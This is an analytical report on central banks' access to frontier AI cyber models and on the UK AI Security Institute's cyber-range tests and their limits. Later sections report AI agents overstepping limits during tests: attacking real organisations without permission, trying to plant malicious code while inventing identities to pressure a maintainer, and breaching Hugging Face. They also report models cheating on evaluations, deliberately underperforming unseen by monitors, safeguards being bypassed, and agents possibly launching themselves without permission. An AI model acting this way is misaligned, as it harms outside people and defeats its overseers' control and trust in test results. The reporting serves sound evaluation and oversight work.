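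Some American banks were already working with the model, so they knew more about it than the supervisors responsible for the whole system. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it had revealed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing, and the heads of Morgan Stanley and BNY said their banks were working with it too. S&P Global also lists Goldman Sachs among the banks that confirmed access on their earnings calls.

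Some American authorities also lacked access. Semafor reported that in April the Treasury was still seeking access to the model to look for vulnerabilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, did not have the model either, although some other government agencies were using it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

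### Why European banks had to wait

Anthropic had intended to give European banks access early. On 16 April, its head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Ten days later, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that European banks might get it within days or weeks, after security checks.

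Neither plan worked out. Aaj English's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reported that on 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said euro area banks still had no access. He added that this made it even more important for them to prepare. On 29 May Bailey said Anthropic was willing to give British banks a trial, but the plan had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration", according to MEXC's *Bailey says UK banks still cannot access Mythos, blames US political hold-up* (2026).

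Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. Relations between the two were already bad because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its technology. Foreign banks therefore needed the cooperation of both Anthropic and the US government.

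Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, objected on grounds of competition as well as security, arguing in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions". How much a bank loses by being left out depends on whose software has the flaw. If JPMorgan reports a flaw in a program that a Frankfurt bank also uses, the patch protects both. But JPMorgan has no reason, and probably no permission, to search the Frankfurt bank's own code. Giving the model to software makers first, as Anthropic did, is therefore a sensible way to protect many banks quickly, but it does little for the old, custom-built systems many banks use.

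British banks had an alternative in OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI offered it to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, while NatWest and Santander were already using it, according to Retail Banker International. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse fewer legitimate security tasks, which banks need when they attack their own systems to test them. It did not intend the model to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5.

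### A briefing, a trial and a structured test

In May Anthropic agreed to a request from Bailey, the FSB's chair, to brief the board's members on the cyber vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) presented this as a response to fears that EU banks would learn nothing about the model. Neither side commented publicly, so it is unclear how much detail Anthropic offered. Anthropic had a reason to keep unpatched flaws out of any briefing for the whole board, because the FSB's members include authorities from China, which the company's April announcement listed among the sources of state-sponsored attacks.

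A briefing gives supervisors information they can use but can't check. Suppose a developer tells them that its model found 30 serious flaws in a popular payment program. The supervisors can ask the program's maker when patches will be ready and tell banks to prepare. They can also ask how much expert work it took to find the flaws, but they have to trust the developer's answer. The model might have produced 40 reports in a day, 30 of them correct, in which case an unskilled criminal could do the same. Or it might have produced 3,000 reports, and a team of specialists might have spent two months picking out the 30 real flaws, in which case a criminal would need specialists too.

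An authority learns more if it can use the model itself. A central bank could run the model on its own settlement system, fix the flaws it finds, and see how much expert help it needs. But such tests are a poor measure of the model's ability. If the model finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the staff may have given bad instructions or stopped too early. Central banks that test the model on different systems also can't easily compare their results.

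In a structured test, the testers fix the tasks, tools, budget and scoring in advance. They might plant 50 flaws in a copy of the payment program and give two models ten attempts each under the same conditions. The new model might find 35 flaws on average and raise 15 false alarms, while last year's model finds 10 and raises 200. Supervisors could use these results to measure how much the danger has grown, and repeat the test when the next model appears. AISI ran tests of this general kind on Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts.

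A briefing can't replace such a test because the developer has chosen both what to measure and what to report. The supervisors would be unlikely to notice an honest mistake in the developer's method, let alone a flattering omission. But a briefing can include information that a test would miss. The developer may know which real programs need patching this week, which a supervisor couldn't learn from a score of 35 out of 50.

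Project Glasswing didn't provide independent scrutiny of the model either. Anthropic chose the members, gave them free use of the model, and asked them to secure software, not to evaluate the model. A member that wanted to publish an unflattering comparison would have depended on Anthropic for continued access. The announcement suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but it didn't suggest this for testing Anthropic's models.

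### Expansion, release and shutdown in June

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing from roughly 50 organisations to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Crisanto and colleagues list the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, among the organisations that gained access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also reportedly received it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

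One week later Anthropic released two newer models, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) placed in the same class as Mythos. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, while the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers. Through Fable 5, a European bank could now use the same underlying model as Glasswing's members, but the safeguards restricted the hacking abilities a bank would most want to try on its own systems.

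This lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received the government's export control directive, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. Crisanto and colleagues say the cut-off applied only to non-American users, but the company's account is probably more reliable on this point. An American bank would also have found it hard to guarantee that none of its foreign employees used the models.

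The directive did not cover Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing members could apparently keep using the older Mythos Preview. About 200 organisations kept this access, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what a test result meant. According to Anthropic, officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Before the release, the US government, AISI and private testers had joined Anthropic's teams in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a single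 method that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

This account comes mainly from Anthropic, because the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. But the episode shows why testers need to agree in advance on what would count as a dangerous result. One narrow bypass is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but to find out whether the model gives attackers something new, testers also need to try the same task on competing models. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

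On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American organisations, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported. The group had about 100 members, including government agencies, banks and infrastructure providers. The department's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). The government then lifted the controls on both models, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

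### Who still lacked access in July

Access to Mythos 5 remained limited after the export controls ended. On 14 July Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and an AI adviser to the British government, said that very few banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the British arms of American lenders. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States and was coordinating further expansion with the US government. Rees argued in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers) that Britain should build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. She was concerned about dependence on a foreign supplier and its government, which Crisanto and colleagues describe as a source of "sovereign access risks".

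The Fed was still waiting for access as well on 15 July, more than three months after it helped to warn the banks. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that day that he had been asking for access to Mythos and other new models, both for the Fed and for other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. A lack of direction within the government may have contributed to the delay. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at US agencies complained in June that the White House had not told them clearly how to get and use the model.

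An earlier report seems to conflict with Warsh's account. In May, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Fed and another bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), were pausing some cyber examinations while "both regulators and banks test the new technology". The report's anonymous sources may have meant other models, or only the OCC. Warsh's public testimony is stronger evidence about the Fed.

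| Institutions | April and May | June to mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | JPMorgan and Bank of America had Mythos Preview from the start; Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and BNY soon followed | Some banks were among the roughly 100 US organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June |
| Banks in Britain | Bailey said on 29 May that British banks had no access | A very small number had access, mainly British arms of US lenders |
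| Euro area banks | No access as of 13 May | Still no access to restricted versions on 8 July, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) |
| Market operators | Anthropic named none | The New York Stock Exchange and Swift joined in the June expansion |
| Federal Reserve | No access | Still asking on 15 July |
| ECB and Bank of England | No publicly known access | No publicly known access |
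| Government model testers | AISI tested Mythos Preview | AISI and the US government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release |

### Access to the newest models

Anthropic has since moved from choosing a few partners to taking applications. In August it opened Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders, partly through other cybersecurity companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, verified users in all three tiers have been able since 6 October to use the newest Mythos models, now 5.1 and 5.2, with fewer safeguards that restrict security work.

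The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, and allows up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access is for the riskiest tests of critical systems, including the infrastructure for transfers between banks, and allows up to 25 people. Existing Glasswing members move to this top tier.

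A euro area bank that had no way to get access to Mythos in July can therefore apply today, and so can a central bank that wants to test its own systems. Access to the top tier still depends partly on the US government, which reviews every application for it together with Anthropic. Anthropic sets no target date for a decision. A foreign central bank that wants to run the most dangerous tests on its payment system would have to describe its plans to an American company and expect American officials to take part in the review.

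The scheme suits banks better than supervisors. Approval normally covers security work on an organisation's own code and infrastructure, and Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers. A supervisor examining the banks it oversees doesn't clearly fit either category. The scheme also isn't meant for measuring the model itself. Testing how well Mythos 5.2 writes exploits would require at least the second tier, and some of Anthropic's safeguards might still interfere with the results.

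Anthropic doesn't publish a list of approved organisations. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in November Warsh had Fed staff preparing for several possible effects of AI, including attacks on critical infrastructure. It is not publicly known whether those staff, the ECB or the Bank of England can use the newest Mythos models.

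## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: methods, results and limits

Central banks without access to the newest models can still learn from AISI, which publishes much of what it finds. The UK government founded AISI in 2023. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so its tests measure what a model can do without them.

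On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation, failed every time.

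Zero Energy imitates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it and that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than the ranges AISI used in April, and that its designers planted no attack path, so the models had to find unintended ones. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

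The test was still easier than a real attack. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed, the error can't explain the whole difference between the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised AISI on the range, responded to the result by urging organisations to redo their risk assessments.

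### Isolated security challenges

Many of AISI's measurements come from short exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a string of characters, the "flag", where only a successful attacker can reach it, such as in a file behind a flawed login page. The model gets hacking tools and a limited number of tokens, and works without human help. The attempt counts as a success if the model submits the correct string. Because nobody has to judge the attack itself, scoring takes little effort and the results are hard to dispute.

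AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could solve the easiest tasks, while the expert tasks typically require more than ten years of experience in the field. A model usually gets five attempts at each task, and AISI reports the average success rate.

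AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at these tasks, Mythos Preview in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to show which model is better. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview gave it 73%, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also describes the gap as within the margin of error.

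Scores also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare models over several years, and up to 50 million to test what the newest models can do on hard tasks. Criminals set their own token limits, so scores under the lower limit understate the danger.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each solved roughly 70% of AISI's expert tasks. On ExploitGym, which is not part of AISI's suite, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of 898 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%).

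A 17% pass rate on ExploitGym isn't reassuring, partly because the test gives no credit for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the scoring of a later version with 869 exercises. The model has to run its own code on the target machine and retrieve a flag, and an AI judge has to confirm that it used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut.

### A company network and a power plant

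An attacker who wants to stop a bank's payments has to complete many steps in the right order. Isolated challenges don't test this, so AISI built cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate zones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

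The model starts with a foothold inside the network, as if someone had already stolen an employee's login. It gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. AISI counts how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the model completes on average. The average measures progress even when a model never finishes. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of its ten attempts.

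The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on a simulated power plant. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the test showed little about how the model would handle industrial control systems.

In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Because a developer can improve a model without changing its name, a supervisor who relies on a pre-release test needs to know which version the testers had.

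| Range | Defences | Model and date of AISI's report | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5, first result, spring 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
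| Zero Energy | Stronger, but nobody watching | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, but nobody watching | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger, but nobody watching | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few, and luck affects the result. Suppose the newer Mythos Preview has a true success rate *p*, the share of attempts it would complete if AISI ran The Last Ones thousands of times. In a batch of ten, the observed share varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10). A common rule is to keep every value of *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard deviations, because results further away than that occur only about 5% of the time. With six successes in ten, the condition is

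|0.6 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10),

which holds for any *p* between about 31% and 83%. The result therefore fits a model that fails more than two times in three, and it also fits one that succeeds five times in six.

For three successes in ten, the same rule gives 11% to 60%, which overlaps a lot with the first range. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence.

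The Zero Energy results are much clearer, and luck can't plausibly explain the difference between the models. The newer model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least 76% under the same rule, while the older model never succeeded.

Repeated attempts make the exact success rate less important to a bank. Even at 31%, a model would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 84% of the time, provided nobody noticed the failures.

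### Doubling every few months

To track progress, AISI estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of the longest tasks it can complete 80% of the time. Length here means how long a human expert would need for each isolated challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 5.9 when *d* is 4.7 and about 2.8 when *d* is 8. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 94 minutes after one year at the faster pace and 45 minutes at the slower one. After two years, the figures would be about nine hours and two hours, a large difference for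 a supervisor who gives banks two years to replace an old system.

The estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or roughly five- to eightfold growth a year. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI on software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

The measurements of human time are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, so the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability. AISI said in May that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend, and that it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off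 jump or the start of a faster trend. The Zero Energy result makes a one-off jump less likely, but it doesn't provide a new doubling time, because AISI calculates that from the isolated challenges alone.

A sixfold longer horizon also doesn't mean six times as much danger. Some tasks that take people days may be useless to criminals, while one that takes ten minutes may give them access to a bank's payment server.

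### When anyone can download the same ability

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can do this once a model's parameters are public, because people can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. AISI therefore measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the isolated challenges as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it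 has few ranges and can't always tell why a model gets stuck.

Open models were also cheaper. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the cheapest but not the best value for an attacker, because it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed, non-frontier model that was seven months older.

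AISI warned in July that these results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, while leading US models averaged 76.2%. That suggested that open models might not repeat the jump, but Kimi K3's successor has since caught up with the summer's closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the lag was about five months.

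Because of this lag, a test result for a closed model gives banks a rough deadline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag holds, a model that anyone can download will match it between early January and early April 2027. AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, almost three months after the release. A bank that started work that day and needed six months to isolate its payment systems would finish in June 2027, after even the later of those dates.

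The deadline could be too early or too late. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy, so OpenAI's lead may last longer than usual. But criminals don't always have to wait for an open model. The attacker in the Mexican case used closed commercial products and got around their refusals.

### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, no software that detects intruders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The lack of detection matters a lot for an attack with many steps. If a defender had a 3% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, the attacker would get through about 38% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, this falls to about 3%. These chances are invented, and a good attacker would take fewer steps that risk detection, but they show how a model that does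 well in these tests could usually fail on a monitored network.

Some evidence suggests that current models are worse at evading detection than at attacking. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a set of short challenges. According to OpenAI, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evading detection.

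The networks are also small, and none of the three ranges resembles a bank. A large bank has many thousands of machines, including old systems that run software found nowhere else. An intruder who controls its office network can't necessarily move money. Two employees may have to approve a large payment, fraud software may block it, and staff compare the bank's records with those of other institutions. A range built to answer a supervisor's questions would need copies of these controls. Its scoring would have to show whether the model could alter payments without anyone noticing the next day, or stop payments for longer than the bank could tolerate.

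No range modelled on a financial firm appears to be public. OpenAI lists a major intrusion into international financial systems, with losses in the billions of dollars, among the catastrophic scenarios it considers when designing safeguards, but it does not report having built a simulated bank.

Tests on general ranges are still useful to banks, because banks' office networks use much of the same software as other companies' networks. The attackers in South Korea got in through systems for employees and loan brokers. AISI's results are most informative about this early part of an attack, and much less so about what happens once the intruder reaches the payment systems.

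A score can also be too high because the model took a shortcut. On 21 July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models may also remember answers from their training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, but OpenAI believes that memory may have inflated the result. In one case the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than its predecessor, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement.

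Other errors make scores too low. AISI uses fairly simple software to connect the models to their tools, and it expects results on the ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that the model did so in AISI's tests, but it gives testers a reason to examine how a model failed as well as how often.

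### Tests that reached real systems

An AI agent being tested can also get into outside systems by accident. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent working on ExploitGym got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the accident on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. OpenAI has since isolated its most capable models more strictly and monitors all their work with tools, with staff on call to stop it. It also ran later ExploitGym tests offline.

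One week after that disclosure, AISI discovered an incident of its own. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, all with open internet access. In ten runs, AI agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

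AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Clear instructions seem to help. In AISI's later simulations of similar situations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited it. That rate is still too high for a tester who runs thousands of attempts with a model that can break into real companies.

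Central banks that want to test models themselves would need a very secure laboratory, because an agent that escaped from a test inside a central bank could already be close to the payment system. Even AISI, a specialist body, had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, which may partly explain why the Zero Energy result came out three months after the model did.

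The incidents also make it hard to argue that these abilities exist only in simulations, because an agent got into Hugging Face's real systems. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and AISI's agent failed because a person became suspicious. The Last Ones includes neither detection nor people who might become suspicious.

Tests on real software give mixed results too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, however, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to take over a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The two testers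 may have defined "hardened" differently, and OpenAI gave the model up to 64 helper agents.

AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges and to track how AI-assisted attacks perform in authorised tests of real systems. Until it publishes such results, a bank can learn more about its own exposure by letting skilled testers use the newest models against its systems. The bank would need to control the models' access to its suppliers and the internet at least as tightly as AISI now does.

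## The Bank of England's call for testing before release

The Bank of England leaves testing of frontier models to AISI, but by July 2026 it was calling for more tests before models are widely released. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank, had accused it of a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. The committee was concerned about market shocks that AI might cause, and wanted AI-specific stress tests to prepare banks for them.

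Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on 1 April, six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she pointed to the Bank's principles for managing model risk, the survey of AI use it runs every two years, and its regular meetings with firms. Most of this work concerned AI that banks use themselves. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, was also watching the threat from attackers, but Breeden listed this last of four areas.

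Breeden agreed that stress tests were useful. Bank of England staff were working through scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and were adding AI to the cyber and operational exercises that banks take part in. They were also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents trading in financial markets.

The trading simulations examine how AI models behave in markets, not whether they can break into a bank's systems. In one of them, Project Logos, language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. Suppose a hundred agents each hold £10 million of the same bond, and its price drops by 2%. If twenty of them sell a tenth of their holding, £20 million of bonds reach the market. If all hundred run on similar models and make the same decision, they sell £100 million, the price falls further, and they may sell again. Such an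 experiment could show when this herding happens and whether different instructions would prevent it.

### What the Bank asked of banks in May

On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They addressed it to banks, insurers and the firms that run payment systems and markets. The statement sets out practical steps under operational resilience rules that these firms already have to follow, so supervisors didn't need new powers to press firms to take those steps.

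The steps cover governance, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, outside suppliers, protection, and recovery. For example, suppose someone using a frontier model finds a serious flaw in a free program that a bank uses to read customers' documents. The bank first needs an accurate list of the outside software it runs to know which systems are exposed. Staff then have to decide which of those systems matter most and patch them quickly without breaking anything. Until they finish, strict limits on access should stop an intruder in one system from reaching the others. If that fails, the bank has to restore its services. The board should have paid for all this in advance, including replacing old systems that their makers no longer support.

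Banks also got help from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank co-chairs with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. According to Bailey's July letter to the Treasury Committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, the group brought together firms, authorities, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre in May, and then ran a webinar on reducing the risks. In June it published guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience, which the National Cyber Security Centre helped develop. The group had already published two scenarios for firms to test themselves against, in which attackers use new AI technologies.

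The guidance is voluntary, but a bank that ignored it would probably have to explain why after a serious incident, because its supervisor co-chairs the group that issued the guidance.

### What the Bank took from AISI's results

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* relied on AISI for much of its evidence about what the new models could do. The FPC accepted that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were clearly more capable than earlier models. One of its examples was a reverse-engineering challenge, which involved working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert took about 12 hours.

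The FPC noted that AISI's tests had no active defenders, so they did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank undetected. It also cited METR's finding that the leading AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly set themselves running without permission, but not robustly. METR was not testing attacks on other organisations, so this is only indirect evidence. The FPC warned firms not to assume that such limits would last, because AI had already overcome several others faster than experts expected.

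The committee also warned that the extra patching could cause outages even without an attack. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, but it had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest will be false alarms, but the gap suggests that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. In May the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities in its own products. It normally discloses fewer than five, and AI had found most of the underlying problems.

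The FPC set out three scenarios that differ in how much better AI gets at cyberattacks, how quickly attackers get hold of it, and how quickly firms adapt.

| Scenario | AI and attackers | Firms | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No rapid gains in attack ability, and no rapid spread to attackers | Fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching, and dependence on a few AI companies |
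| Middle case | Models improve, but can't reliably attack well-defended targets on their own | Large firms adapt, many smaller ones lag | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, hits many firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve fast and attackers get them quickly | Adapt too slowly | Unfixed flaws pile up and attackers hit many firms together |

The scenarios help to explain why a central bank would care about tests it doesn't run. Which scenario is more likely depends heavily on how good the newest models are at attacking and how far behind the freely downloadable ones are. Tests of banks can show how well firms are adapting, but they can't measure either of these.

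Events since July have made the best case look less likely. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range, which suggests that attack abilities are improving rapidly. Open models have lagged by about the four to eight months that the FPC expected.

The FPC's July priorities, however, did not include testing models before release. They were aimed mainly at firms and the authorities that oversee them. The committee told firms to plan for a lasting rather than temporary increase in patches. It also warned that AI could change which disruptions count as "severe but plausible", the standard firms use in their planning. For example, an outage at several large banks on the same day might once have seemed too unlikely to prepare for. The committee saw a case for shared defences for smaller firms, which have fewer security staff, and wanted authorities to coordinate more closely across borders.

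### Bailey's two-stage proposal

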